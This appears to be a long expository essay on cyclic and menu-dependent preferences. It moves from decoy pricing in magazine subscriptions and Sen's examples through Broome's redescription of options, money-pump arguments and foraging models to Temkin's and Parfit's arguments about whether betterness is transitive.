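When only the web-only and print-and-web subscriptions are compared, they tie. Adding the print-only subscription to the reference group gives print-and-web a group score of (0 + 0 + 2)/3 = 0.67, web-only a score of 0.33 and print-only a score of −1. Print-and-web now leads because it beats print-only by a larger margin than web-only does.

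This can happen because the value margins are not additive. The margin of print and web over print only is 2, and the margin of print only over web only is 1. If the margins were additive, print and web would beat web only by 3, but it does so by 2. The cycle sum is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and the lead of 0.33 is a third of that. If the margin of print and web over print only were 1, the margins would be additive, and print and web would tie with web only on both menus.

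New prices turn the same value judgements into an open cycle. Let web only stay at $60, while print and web costs $130 and print only costs $80. On Klimenko's scale, each $30 saved is worth one point, which gives:

- Web only beats print and web by 7/3 − 2 = 1/3.
- Print and web beats print only by 2 − 5/3 = 1/3.
- Print only beats web only by 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

One weakness of Klimenko's explanation is that it needs the web-only and print-and-web subscriptions to be almost equally attractive when compared directly. Yet 68 per cent of Ariely's students and 85 per cent of Klimenko's chose web-only. Klimenko allows for a small direct lead, and the order still reverses if that lead is less than half a point. So the explanation works only if most of those students had a very slight preference for web-only. Near-ties did matter in Crosetto and Gaudeul's (2023) experiments, where the decoy effect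 was strong in the first few seconds but faded within about 20 seconds unless the two main options had the same value.

The other weakness is that the price of the print-only subscription doesn't affect the order of the other two. Price margins are additive, so they add nothing to the cycle sum, and print and web would lead web only by the same 0.33 if print only cost $80 or even $20. But print only is a decoy because it costs as much as print and web.

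Adding up each option's ranks on a fixed set of attributes avoids this problem. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that a decoy can reverse the order of two options when a person combines the criteria this way. For example, a buyer might give an option one point for each rival it beats on value and half a point for each tie, score price the same way, and multiply the price points by 1.2.

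| Menu | Web only | Print and web | Print only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 1.2 | 1.0 | – |
| Three options, print only at $120 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Three options, print only at $80 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

This is the Borda count again, with criteria in place of voters. The buyer ranks the options consistently on each criterion, but the print-and-web subscription comes first overall only if a print-only subscription is also offered at the higher price.

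### Information or manipulation

Ariely considers the students' choices irrational. Klimenko replies that few people know what a subscription is worth to them, so they have to judge by comparing offers. A buyer can infer from the print-only price that the printed magazine is expensive, and presumably good, and that web access comes free with it. Klimenko adds that buyers who never cared whether they were getting a good deal would often pay too much.

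*Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) cites several studies of a "phantom" decoy effect, in which people favour the option that beats the decoy even though they can't buy the decoy. This is consistent with the idea that people learn something from the decoy, but the paper's model explains both the ordinary and the phantom effect by association. In the model, noticing either the decoy or the option that beats it prompts a person to consider both.

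People also seem to learn how far to trust a decoy. Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, had 302 people choose among three shapes in each of 40 rounds. Participants earned the area of their chosen shape minus its price. In every round, one shape had a decoy, a smaller, more expensive version of the same shape. For some participants the shape with the decoy was usually the best of the three, and for others it rarely was. In 12 test rounds, the shape with the decoy was equally likely to be best or second best, and people chose it more often the more reliably such shapes had been best before. But participants saw what every shape would have earned them after each choice, and magazine subscribers rarely get that kind of feedback.

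The objection to Klimenko's defence is that the seller chooses the options and their prices. Klimenko concedes this and imagines a seller who could reasonably charge $80 for print only but lists it at $130 to make print and web look attractive. The print only option is then disinformation. In the example with ranks, raising the price of print only from $80 to $120 is enough to move print and web from last place to first. If nobody buys print only, the seller can list it at any price without losing a sale, so its price is weak evidence of what the magazine is worth.

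Klimenko suggests that buyers protect themselves by weighting each option in the reference group by its market share. With the original margins, the print-and-web option's lead then equals the print-only option's share of the total weight, so a 2 per cent share cuts the lead from 0.33 to 0.02. This protects only buyers who know the market shares, and they are likely to know the usual prices too. The argument from information is therefore convincing when competition sets the prices on the menu, but much less so when a single seller sets them.

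### One ordering for each menu

We can represent choices like these by giving each menu its own ordering. For each menu S, the ordering ≥_S ranks all the options in S without cycles, and the person chooses whatever is at the top. An absolute ranking is the special case in which the orderings for different menus always agree about the options they share. Group scores produce an ordering for each menu if the menu serves as the reference group.

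With no further restrictions, this representation fits any choices whatsoever, since we can always put the chosen option at the top of that menu's ordering. To predict anything, we need conditions that connect one menu with another. Two standard ones, stated here for choices without ties, are:

- Contraction consistency: if a person chooses an option from a menu, they also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it.
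- Expansion consistency: if a person chooses an option from each of two menus, they also choose it from the two menus combined.

Contraction consistency is the version of independence of irrelevant alternatives that applies when a person always makes the same choice from the same menu. If it holds for every menu, a single order explains all the person's choices.

The next table gives two families of orderings. In the subscription column, A is web only, B is print and web, and C is print only. This column shows the majority choices in Ariely's groups as if one person had made them. That this person would choose web only over print only is an assumption.

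| Menu | Cyclic pairs | Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B | A, B |
| B and C | B, C | B, C |
| A and C | C, A | A, C |
| A, B and C | A, B, C | B, A, C |

Every menu in the table has a perfect order, but in the column of cyclic pairs, the choices from two-option menus form a cycle. Contraction consistency fails there because the person chooses A from all three options but C from A and C. It would fail whatever the person chose from the full menu, because each option loses to one of the others. Expansion consistency holds because no option wins both of its pairs.

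The pairwise choices in the subscription column form an order, with no cycle. Contraction consistency still fails, because the person chooses B from all three options but A from A and B. Expansion consistency also fails, because A beats B and C separately but isn't chosen from all three. A test that uses only pairs would miss both failures. Such tests may miss much of the inconsistency in people's choices, since Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *Categorize Then Choose*, found in their experiment that menu effects caused more of it than pairwise cycles did.

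### Reasonable choices that depend on the menu

Breaking contraction consistency is not always a mistake. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Sen's examples include these:

- A dinner guest would like an apple but thinks it rude to take the last one. If there is one apple in the bowl, the guest takes nothing. If there are two, the guest takes one.
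- Someone likes cake but never takes the largest slice. Offered a small and a medium slice, they take the small one. If there is also a large slice, they take the medium one.
- An acquaintance invites someone to tea, and they accept rather than go home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, they go home.

Each of these people violates contraction consistency. The person with the cake chooses the medium slice when all three are offered, but the small slice when the large one is removed. They follow a simple rule on every menu, ranking the largest slice last and the rest from bigger to smaller. Adding the large slice therefore reverses the order of the small and medium slices, just as adding the print-only option reverses the order of the other two subscriptions.

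The reasons differ, however. The guest and the cake eater follow a norm about the menu itself and learn nothing about the other options from the extra apple or slice, whereas the person invited to tea learns something about the acquaintance. Luce and Raiffa gave a similar example in 1957, in which a diner at an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon rather than steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs. The diner doesn't want frogs' legs but takes them as a sign of a good cook.

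On Klimenko's reading, the subscription is the same kind of case as the tea and the restaurant, which is why it is open to abuse. A restaurant could list frogs' legs it never serves in order to sell more steak, but a host can hardly deceive a guest about which slice is largest.

Hudík points out in *When x Becomes x′* that choosing x from two options and y from three is inconsistent only if x and y are the same options on both menus. Taking the last apple is arguably not the same as taking one of two. Whether or not we redescribe the options, Sen's examples don't justify every menu effect. The cake eater can name a norm that explains the change, and a subscriber who switches to print and web needs a reason too.

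### A ranking that holds on every menu

If someone's choices depend on the menu, an adviser can still look for comparisons that hold across every menu. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes ranking x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, even if they sometimes choose something other than x.

This relation has no cycles. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, and consider the menu of all three. The person could not choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available. But they have to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument rules out a cycle of any length, provided that the person chooses something from the menu of all the options in the cycle.

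But the relation need not be transitive. In the column of cyclic pairs, the person chooses B only when A is absent, so A ranks above B. They choose C only when B is absent, so B ranks above C. But A and C are unranked, because the person chooses C from the two of them and A from all three. The transitive core would leave all three options unranked because it uses only the pairs, while this relation also uses the choice from the full menu, which breaks the cycle.

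In the subscription column, web-only and print-and-web both rank above print-only, but neither ranks above the other. For the cake eater, the large slice ranks below the other two, and the small and medium slices are not ranked against each other. So an adviser who uses this relation cannot say whether the buyers who switched to print-and-web were better or worse off, which is what people most want to know about a decoy.

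Bernheim and Rangel show that any criterion that ranks more options than theirs will sometimes rank what a person chose below something else they could have had. But their criterion can mislead when people overlook options. If a shopper never notices y when x is on the shelf, they will never choose y while x is available, so the criterion will rank x above y even if the shopper would have liked y better. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* notes that a model of choice with limited attention can give different guidance from Bernheim and Rangel's criterion.

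Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their relation leaves some options unranked, and say that it can be refined, for example by setting aside choices that there is good reason to distrust. If an adviser decides that the print-only option misled the buyers and ignores the choice from the full menu, then web-only ranks above print-and-web. But the proof that there are no cycles relies on choices from larger menus. In the column of cyclic pairs, ignoring the choice from all three options brings back the cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

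## A traveller who does not want to be a coward: putting the context into the option

Sen's dinner guest is consistent if taking the last apple counts as a different option from taking one of two. In the early 1990s the philosopher John Broome examined how far this kind of redescription can go, using a traveller called Maurice who chooses between holidays two at a time:

- Between home and Rome, Maurice stays at home, because sightseeing bores him.
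- Between Rome and mountaineering, he goes to Rome, because mountaineering frightens him.
- Between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

His choices form a cycle, with home over Rome, Rome over the mountains and the mountains over home.

### Splitting one option into two

"Home" covers two different things here. If Maurice turns down Rome, he only misses some sightseeing. If he turns down the mountains, he has to think of himself as a coward. Listing the two separately gives four options, which he can rank from best to worst:

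1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down the mountains

All three of his choices fit this order, so the cycle is gone and each option can have a single score. This method keeps one order and adds options, whereas the menu orderings in the last section change the order and leave the options fixed. If all three holidays are available, for instance, staying at home means turning down both of the others, which is a fifth option. Maurice will stay at home if he doesn't think that cowardly, and go to Rome if he does.

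### Any cycle can disappear this way

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, describes a man called Fred who is choosing lunch. Pizza costs $2, spaghetti $4 and saltimbocca, a veal dish, $6. Fred likes the dearer dishes better. A difference of $2 hardly matters to him, but a difference of $4 does. Baumann gives these margins:

| Pair | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
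| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

The taste margins add up to zero around the loop, so the whole cycle sum of 0.797 comes from money.

Few people would say that pizza becomes a different lunch when the alternative is saltimbocca. But if we may split options freely, we can treat "pizza when compared with spaghetti" and "pizza when compared with saltimbocca" as different options, and do the same for the other dishes. The three lunches become six options, each of which appears in only one comparison, so the preferences can't form a loop.

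The problem with putting the context into the option is that transitivity then rules nothing out, because it applies only when the same option appears in two comparisons, and no option does. The same treatment would also split a consistent set of preferences into three unrelated ones. Baumann adds that the economist Paul Anand used this method in the opposite direction, to redescribe transitive preferences as intransitive ones.

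Broome took the objection seriously. If rationality requires only consistent preferences, and people may describe their options however they like, then nobody's preferences ever violate that requirement.

### Broome's test and its critics

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Fred's pizza tastes and costs the same whichever dish he rejects, so he seems to have no reason to prefer one version to the other. The pizza therefore counts as one option, and the cycle remains.

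Maurice's case is less clear, and Broome leaves open whether he is rational. If turning down the mountains really is cowardly, and it is reasonable to mind that, then the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes and his preferences do not cycle. Otherwise, they are the same outcome and his preferences do cycle.

Under Broome's test, transitivity again rules out some preferences, but the test requires a separate judgement about which differences a person may reasonably care about. We can't infer that judgement from Maurice's choices, because they are the same on either view.

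Baumann would rather keep the ordinary descriptions and give up transitivity as a general requirement. He thinks Fred's preferences cycle for two harmless reasons. Fred cares about both taste and money, and one difference of $4 bothers him far more than two differences of $2. Baumann still expects transitivity from someone who judges by a single criterion. A person who cares only about taste and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana is irrational.

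Anand questioned whether a cycle of preferences is inconsistent. As Veit (2024) explains in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Anand argued that the charge of inconsistency assumes that preferences stay the same when someone adds or removes options. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared "preferred to" with "longer than", which has to be transitive for us to measure length. Anand offered sports teams as a rival comparison, since a lower team may have the right players to beat the league leaders. His point was that Davidson's comparison doesn't prove that preferences work like lengths, and he did not claim that they work like sports teams.

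In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts Broome's approach but changes the wording, so that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. The new wording keeps apart outcomes that Broome's would merge, namely those so unlike each other that a rational person would neither prefer one nor be indifferent.

One objection to the new wording involves coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. Suppose a drinker can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. If rationality requires indifference wherever the drinker tastes no difference, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two is the same as three, but one differs from three, which is impossible. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can notice a difference between one lump and two, because only the cup with one lump tastes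 different from the cup with three. The transitive core uses the same kind of indirect comparison to recover an order hidden by ties.

### Pairs that nobody can offer

Maurice's four options make six pairs, but he can face only three of them. He cannot choose between mountaineering and "home, having turned down Rome", because if he stays at home when mountaineering is the alternative, he has turned down the mountains. He also cannot choose between Rome and "home, having turned down the mountains", or between the two ways of staying at home.

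So half of the comparisons in his new order cannot be tested. Suppose Maurice told us that he ranked mountaineering above the option of staying at home after turning down Rome. His preferences among that option, Rome and mountaineering would again form a cycle, but it could never show up in his choices and no trader could exploit it.

Gustafsson answers by asking which feature of the options Maurice may reasonably care about. It is presumably the cowardice, not the list of alternatives. "Home, having turned down Rome" is then the same outcome as "home, without being a coward", and someone could offer him a choice between that outcome and mountaineering. For example, if he had come back from a dangerous climb the week before, nobody would think him a coward for resting. If he then stayed at home, his choices would fit the order of four. If he still went mountaineering, cowardice could not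 have been his reason for avoiding home, and his preferences would really be cyclic.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Many philosophers and economists think that cyclic preferences are irrational because a trader could use them to take a person's money. They call this the money-pump argument. In Gustafsson's version, set in 1955, a dean has three contracts for a new member of staff:

- A: full professor at $5,000
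- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, since the higher rank is worth more to them than $500. But they prefer C to A, because $1,000 is worth more than the rank. They start with A, and the dean charges $20 for every swap.

| Swap | New contract | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | Assistant professor | $20 |
| C for B | Associate professor | $40 |
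| B for A | Full professor | $60 |

The candidate prefers the new contract every time, but ends up with the original one and $60 less. The dean can then start again. The argument requires only that someone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least a small amount for it, so the price doesn't have to be $20.

If each margin is the most that a person would pay for a swap, the most a trader can take in one trip around the loop is the cycle sum. Preferences without a cycle can therefore be vulnerable too. In the first section's example, A leads B by 2, B leads C by 2 and A leads C by 1. If these are dollars, a person who owns C will pay up to $2 for B and another $2 for A, and will then trade A for C plus $1. They end up with C again, having lost up to $3. The three items alone do not form a cycle, but combinations of items and money do, just as Klimenko's products formed one when price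 was added to quality. If the margins are additive, the cycle sum is zero and the trader can't make a profit.

### When the rejected option affects the value

Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), argue that the money pump fails if the value of an option depends on what the person rejected. They imagine three runners, A, B and C. A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.65. A gambler who always backs the likelier winner in each pair has cyclic preferences.

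Suppose the gambler has bet on A in a race against B. A trader offers to exchange the bet for one on C, pointing out that C usually beats A. The gambler refuses, because C isn't running. The trader could instead replace B with C in the race and let the gambler back C. This raises the chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.65, which might be worth $10 if the prize is $100. The gambler is choosing between races, which can be ranked by the chance of winning they offer, and won't pay for any further change because neither of the other races offers a better chance.

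Regret can have the same effect. Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare three pieces of news about shares:

- You bought 800 shares yesterday, and they have gone up by $1 each.
- Shares that you haven't touched for months have gone up by $900 in total.
- You sold 1,000 of your 2,000 shares yesterday, and they have gone up by $1 each.

You might prefer the first to the second because you would feel clever, and the second to the third because you would regret the sale. You might also prefer the third to the first, because the extra $200 would make up for the regret. Nobody can sell you these outcomes one after another, because the feelings depend on what you did the day before.

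Something similar protects Maurice. Suppose he has turned down Rome and is about to stay at home when a trader offers him mountaineering for $20. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays. He then pays another $20 to go to Rome instead. The trader then offers to let him stay at home for $20 more. If he would still feel like a coward for having given up the mountains, he refuses and goes to Rome. If he wouldn't, he pays and stays at home with a clear conscience, which he couldn't have done by refusing the first offer. In neither case has he paid for something he could have kept for free. But the trader still makes money by spoiling Maurice's best option and then selling him alternatives he now prefers, much as a magazine can profit by choosing what else to offer.

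Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that preferences like these have other disadvantages. Whoever arranges the races can favour one of the runners, and people who can learn to feel less regret may end up with more money.

Their defence doesn't help Fred or the candidate, because a contract pays the same salary whichever other contract the candidate rejects. For such cases Bar-Hillel and Margalit rely instead on Tversky's defence, that a quick way of comparing options saves effort. Baumann defends Fred more directly, arguing that Fred would stop trading once he saw what was happening, and that many people accept intransitive indifference even though a trader could exploit that too. If Fred did lose money, Baumann says, the loss would be unavoidable given his preferences and so not his fault.

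### People who look ahead

Gustafsson agrees that the simple money pump doesn't work on someone who knows about all the offers in advance. Suppose the dean charges $20 only for the last of the three swaps. The candidate can predict that they would accept it. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave them with A and $20 less, while refusing it would leave them with C, which they prefer. So they can safely accept the first swap, knowing they will refuse the second, and end up with C without paying anything.

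*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a different series of offers that does work. The candidate again starts with A and knows the whole plan. The dean makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the negotiation. The table starts with the last offer because the candidate has to reason backwards from it.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Decision |
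|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap A for C | C | A | Accept |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C, through the third offer | Accept |
| First: pay $20 to keep A | A, less $20 | B, through the second offer | Accept |

The candidate pays $20 at once for a contract they already have. Refusing all three offers would have cost nothing, but they know they would accept the third. Gustafsson shows that with a longer series of such offers, the loss can exceed $1 million.

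Earlier money pumps against people who look ahead relied on the weak assumption that someone who had already chosen irrationally would still trust themselves to choose rationally later. This one doesn't need that assumption because the candidate accepts the first offer and the negotiation ends.

One way to resist the money pump is to decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that decision. Gustafsson objects that at the third offer the candidate still prefers C to A, and it is irrational to choose what one likes less. If the decision changes their preferences so that they no longer prefer C to A, they escape only by giving up their cyclic preferences. Gustafsson would give the same reply to critics who object that the money pump assumes fixed preferences.

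The candidate could also split an option, as Maurice did. They might prefer A to B in general, but prefer B to "A, less $20, when I could have kept A for free". They would then refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about this difference for its own sake. The candidate knows they won't end up with A for free, and a lost opportunity shouldn't affect the choice between the options that remain.

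This reply is less secure than the rest of the argument. Gustafsson allows Maurice to care about being a coward but doesn't allow the candidate to care about being exploited. Yet many people would hate for the dean to make a fool of them, and it isn't obvious why that feeling is irrational if shame at cowardice is rational. The money pump therefore relies on the same kind of judgement as Broome's test. It is a strong argument against someone like Fred, who cares only about food and money, but a weaker one against people who care about how they came to have something.

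Maurice also has an answer to the new series of offers. If home is A, Rome is B and mountaineering is C, he will pay $20 at the start to stay at home. But if he refused every offer, he would stay at home as a coward, which is his worst option. The $20 therefore buys him a better outcome, unless paying to avoid the mountains is also cowardly.

### An animal that always maximises its food

If we assume that a foraging animal needs as much food as possible in the time it has, there is less room for argument about what it should care about. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show mathematically that an animal that achieves this goal perfectly can still make cyclic choices. The food in front of it may soon disappear, or something better may turn up, and the options it can see help to predict which will happen.

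A small example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a cycle. An animal has ten minutes left to feed and finds two of the following three items. No other food will appear.

| Item | Food value | Minutes to eat | Minutes until it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 |

- With A and B, the animal should eat A first. B will still be there after four minutes, for a total of 3. If it started with B, A would disappear and it would get only 1.
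- With B and C, it should eat B first. C will still be there after two minutes, for a total of 4. If it started with C, it would get only 3.
- With A and C, it can have only one, because each disappears while it eats the other. It should choose C, which gives it 3 instead of 2.

The animal picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and gets as much food as possible every time. An observer who recorded only its first choices would see a cycle. But the animal is choosing between plans, such as "A and then B" or "C alone", which can be ranked by their total food. Treating the options as plans is like splitting Maurice's option of staying home into two, except that the reason for it is easier to check, because anyone can measure how long the food lasts.

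The animal's cycle doesn't make it a money pump either, because if a trader sold it single items with nothing else to eat, it would always prefer C to A and A to B.

The University of Bristol's press release *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the animal to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. If only houses A and B are for sale, B may be the better choice. But the houses take different amounts of time to renovate, so if house C is also a possibility, it may be best to start with A.

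The release goes too far when it says that preferring an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple "tells us nothing" about how to choose between an orange and an apple. According to BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*, the model produces cycles only for certain food values and chances of food appearing or disappearing. The model is therefore proof that cyclic choices can be best, but not that this explains the cycles researchers have seen in real animals.

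The context can also be the animal's own state. Veit describes a 2007 model by Houston and colleagues in which an animal tries to survive the winter. It can forage in three ways, which yield equally nutritious food but differ in how often they succeed and how likely the animal is to meet a predator. The best strategy includes cyclic choices when the animal's energy reserves are at a middling level. Veit concludes that we should judge the whole strategy rather than each choice separately. His everyday example is a conference guest who takes steak on the first visit to the buffet, salad on the second and peaches on the third. Salad after steak is a different option from salad on an empty stomach, so the guest might seem indecisive only to someone who ignored the order of the visits.

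## Whether one outcome can be better than another only by comparison

A critic can say that someone with cyclic preferences, like Fred, prefers the wrong things. It is harder to say whether outcomes themselves can be better than one another in a cycle. If they can, even someone who judged every pair correctly would rank them in a cycle.

The philosopher Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, approaches this with two questions that he has put to thousands of people in lecture audiences:

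- Is it better to suffer a pain for a certain time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long?
- Is it better to have a very long life with 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, or the same life with 16 bites a month and no torture?

Temkin estimates that over 95 per cent of people choose a shorter pain over a slightly milder one that lasts longer, but also choose one extra mosquito bite a month, however long the life lasts, over two years of torture. A series of steps like the first choice leads from the two years of torture, through ever milder and longer pains, to one extra bite a month for a very long time. By the first judgement, each step makes things worse, so if "better than" is transitive, the torture must be better than the bites, which almost everyone denies. Temkin calls this a spectrum argument.

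A show of hands is weak evidence about such extreme cases. *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity* (Bosco, 2020) cites an argument that people attend most to whatever differs most, which is duration in the first question and intensity in the second. Temkin no longer claims to have proved that betterness can cycle. He thinks that transitivity and the two answers are each very plausible but can't all be true, and he is unsure which to give up.

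### Temkin's two views

Temkin traces the conflict to two ways of thinking about value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features, such as how happy, equal or free its people are. We can therefore score each outcome separately. Betterness is then transitive, because "is a higher number than" is transitive. A third outcome can't affect how two others compare, and two equally good outcomes must compare the same way with any third.

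On the Essentially Comparative View, which considerations matter in judging an outcome, or how much they matter, can depend on the outcome it is compared with. For example, it seems right to compare two pains of almost equal intensity by multiplying intensity by duration, but most people don't compare torture with an itch this way. Temkin argues that if different considerations decide different comparisons, there is no reason to expect the results to form an order.

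### Parfit's three populations

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In population A, everyone has a very good life. A-plus contains the same people and a second group whose lives are worth living but much less good. B contains everyone in A-plus, all equally well off. The table gives invented levels of well-being for two groups of ten billion people, where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it.

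| | Original people | Extra people | Sum of the levels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | – | 100 | 100 |
| A-plus | 105 | 55 | 160 | 80 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 170 | 85 |

In the usual version, the original people are no better off in A-plus than in A. Here they gain slightly, a variation that makes A-plus strictly better. Many people find these three judgements plausible:

- A-plus is better than A. The original people gain, and the extra people have lives worth living. A-plus is unequal, but without the inequality the extra people would not exist at all.
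- B is better than A-plus. Everyone exists in both, so inequality now counts against A-plus. B is equal, and its total is higher.
- A is better than B. The original people fall from 100 to 85, and creating extra people doesn't make up for that.

No set of scores is consistent with all three judgements. Ranking by total well-being gives B, A-plus, A, which contradicts the third judgement. It also implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than A. Ranking by average well-being gives A, B, A-plus, which contradicts the first judgement. Temkin points out that ranking by the average has worse consequences in other cases. If billions of people were living in hell, adding billions more who suffered slightly less would raise the average and so count as an improvement.

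Temkin explains such judgements partly through what he calls the Narrow Person-Affecting View. We should make the people who will exist whatever we choose as well off as possible. People whose existence depends on our choice matter only in that we should avoid harming them, and we harm them only if they would have been better off in another available outcome. For two outcomes, a simple way to put numbers on this is to add up the gains and losses of the people who exist in both:

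| Comparison | Original people | Extra people | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus over A | +5 | not counted | +5 |
| B over A-plus | −20 | +30 | +10 |
| A over B | +15 | not counted | +15 |

The original people's gains and losses cancel around the cycle, and the extra people's gain of 30 counts only in the comparison between A-plus and B, so the cycle sum is 30.

The same principle can make two equally good outcomes compare differently with a third. In one of Temkin's examples, ten billion people live at level 1,000. They could rise to 1,100 while a new group comes into existence at 800, or fall to 800 while the same new group comes into existence at 1,100. These two outcomes are equally good when compared with each other, but the first is better than the starting point and the second is worse.

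One could avoid these results by ignoring people's identities and looking only at how many people live at each level. Temkin tries to block this with an infinite row of planets, each with one inhabitant. In one world their levels are −1, −2, −3 and so on, and in another they are −11, −12, −13 and so on. The first world is better on every planet. But suppose the person at −11 in the second world would live on the twenty-first planet of the first world, at −21, and everyone else in the second world would also be twenty planets further along. Everyone in the second world would then be ten points worse off in the first, so the second now seems better.

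The example is strong evidence that identity matters in infinite worlds, but it doesn't carry over to finite ones, because if the row of planets ended, the last 20 people would have nowhere to go. Muñoz also questions whether identity is comparative at all, since few facts about a situation are more internal to it than who is in it.

### A score or a function of two outcomes

On the Internal Aspects View, as Temkin describes it, each outcome has a score r(A), and A is better than B if r(A) is higher than r(B). On the Essentially Comparative View, there are no such scores, only a function v(A,B) of both outcomes, and A is better than B if v(A,B) is positive. This function is a margin, so it reduces to a difference of scores exactly when its values sum to zero around every cycle.

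Even if a function compares outcomes two at a time, each outcome can still have its own score. We can find out who is taller by standing two people back to back, without measuring either, and the gap between them is still the difference between their heights. The same is true of Parfit's populations if every comparison counts everyone's well-being, with 0 for people who don't exist. A-plus is then better than A by 60, B is better than A-plus by 10, and B is better than A by 70. Each number is the difference between the two populations' total well-being.

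A function that fails to reduce does not always produce a cycle, because the result also depends on the numbers. Suppose everyone in B were at level 102 instead of 85, and only people who exist in both outcomes count. A-plus still leads A by 5. B now leads A-plus by 44, because the original people lose 3 and the extra people gain 47, and B leads A by 2. The order is B, A-plus, A. The margins are far from additive, since 44 + 5 is 49, not 2, but there is no cycle.

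In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield distinguishes two possible meanings of Temkin's description. The weaker claim is that an outcome's own features don't give it a degree of goodness. Handfield accepts that betterness can fail to be transitive only if this claim is true, but argues that the claim can be true even if betterness is transitive. He invents the relation "more fleepish": one object is more fleepish than another if it is at least two inches taller, and otherwise the two are unranked. An object 74 inches tall is more fleepish than one of 72 inches, which is more fleepish than one of 70, and the 74-inch object is also more fleepish than the 70-inch one. The relation is transitive, but a 71-inch object is unranked against both the 70-inch and 72-inch objects, so the objects can't all be placed on a single scale of fleepishness.

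A drawback of this view is that some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. If every pair had one and the rankings were transitive, we could give each outcome a number by the method in the first section, and that number would serve as a degree of goodness. Handfield concludes that someone who denies that outcomes have degrees of goodness probably has to accept either unranked pairs or failures of transitivity. He prefers unranked pairs, partly because many philosophers already accept them. Unranked pairs also allow an easier defence against money pumps, since a person can keep what they have whenever a trader offers something that isn't ranked against it.

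### One set of alternatives at a time

The stronger claim is that even the comparison between two outcomes depends on something else, such as what other options are available. Handfield then gives each menu its own betterness relation, like the menu orderings in the section on subscriptions. Each of these relations can be transitive.

The three populations show how this works. As Bosco explains, several philosophers have pointed out that Temkin's person-affecting principle amounts to choosing the outcome with the least harm, where a person's harm is how far they fall below their best available level. With all three populations on the menu, the harms are:

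| | Original people | Extra people | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A-plus | 0 | 30 | 30 |

This ranks A first, B second and A-plus third, with no cycle. But A now ranks above A-plus, whereas A-plus ranked above A when they were the only two options. Handfield anticipates such reversals and concludes that we must always state which menu a judgement applies to.

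Temkin thinks we need more than order within each menu. Someone choosing among seven cars may test two, discard the worse one, and compare the better one with the next until only one is left. These six comparisons find the best car only if no discarded car would have beaten the eventual winner. This method can fail with the populations. If we compare A with A-plus first, we discard A. B then beats A-plus and wins, although A is better than B and ranks first on the full menu.

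Handfield replies that Temkin overrates this convenience. For Handfield, it matters more that any set of alternatives has at least one option no worse than any other, so betterness can still guide the choice. This is a good answer when all the options are known in advance, but it helps less when they turn up one at a time, because learning of a new option can overturn comparisons that seemed settled.

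### Cycles from scores that never change

Muñoz argues that cycles can also arise when each outcome's value stays fixed. We have already seen this with majority rule over criteria. Muñoz gives a more plausible rule for a spectrum of 100 populations. The first has 10¹¹ people at level 100. Each later population has ten times as many people as the one before, at one level lower, so the last has 10¹¹⁰ people at level 1.

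Each population's average and total well-being stay the same in every comparison. The population with the higher total is better unless the averages differ by 99 or more, in which case the one with the higher average is better. Each population then beats the one before it, but the first beats the last. Three populations are enough for a cycle, since the last beats the fiftieth, the fiftieth beats the first, and the first beats the last. The rule has the same form as the one Tversky proposed for gambles, with average well-being in place of the chance of winning.

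Parfit's populations also fit this approach if a score can contain gaps. Suppose A scores (100, –), A-plus (105, 55) and B (85, 85), and each comparison leaves out any position where either outcome has a gap. The margins are again 5, 10 and 15, although each outcome's score stays the same across comparisons. Muñoz concludes that betterness is certain to be transitive only if values stay fixed and can also be ranked like numbers on a line. Temkin had concentrated on whether values stay fixed.

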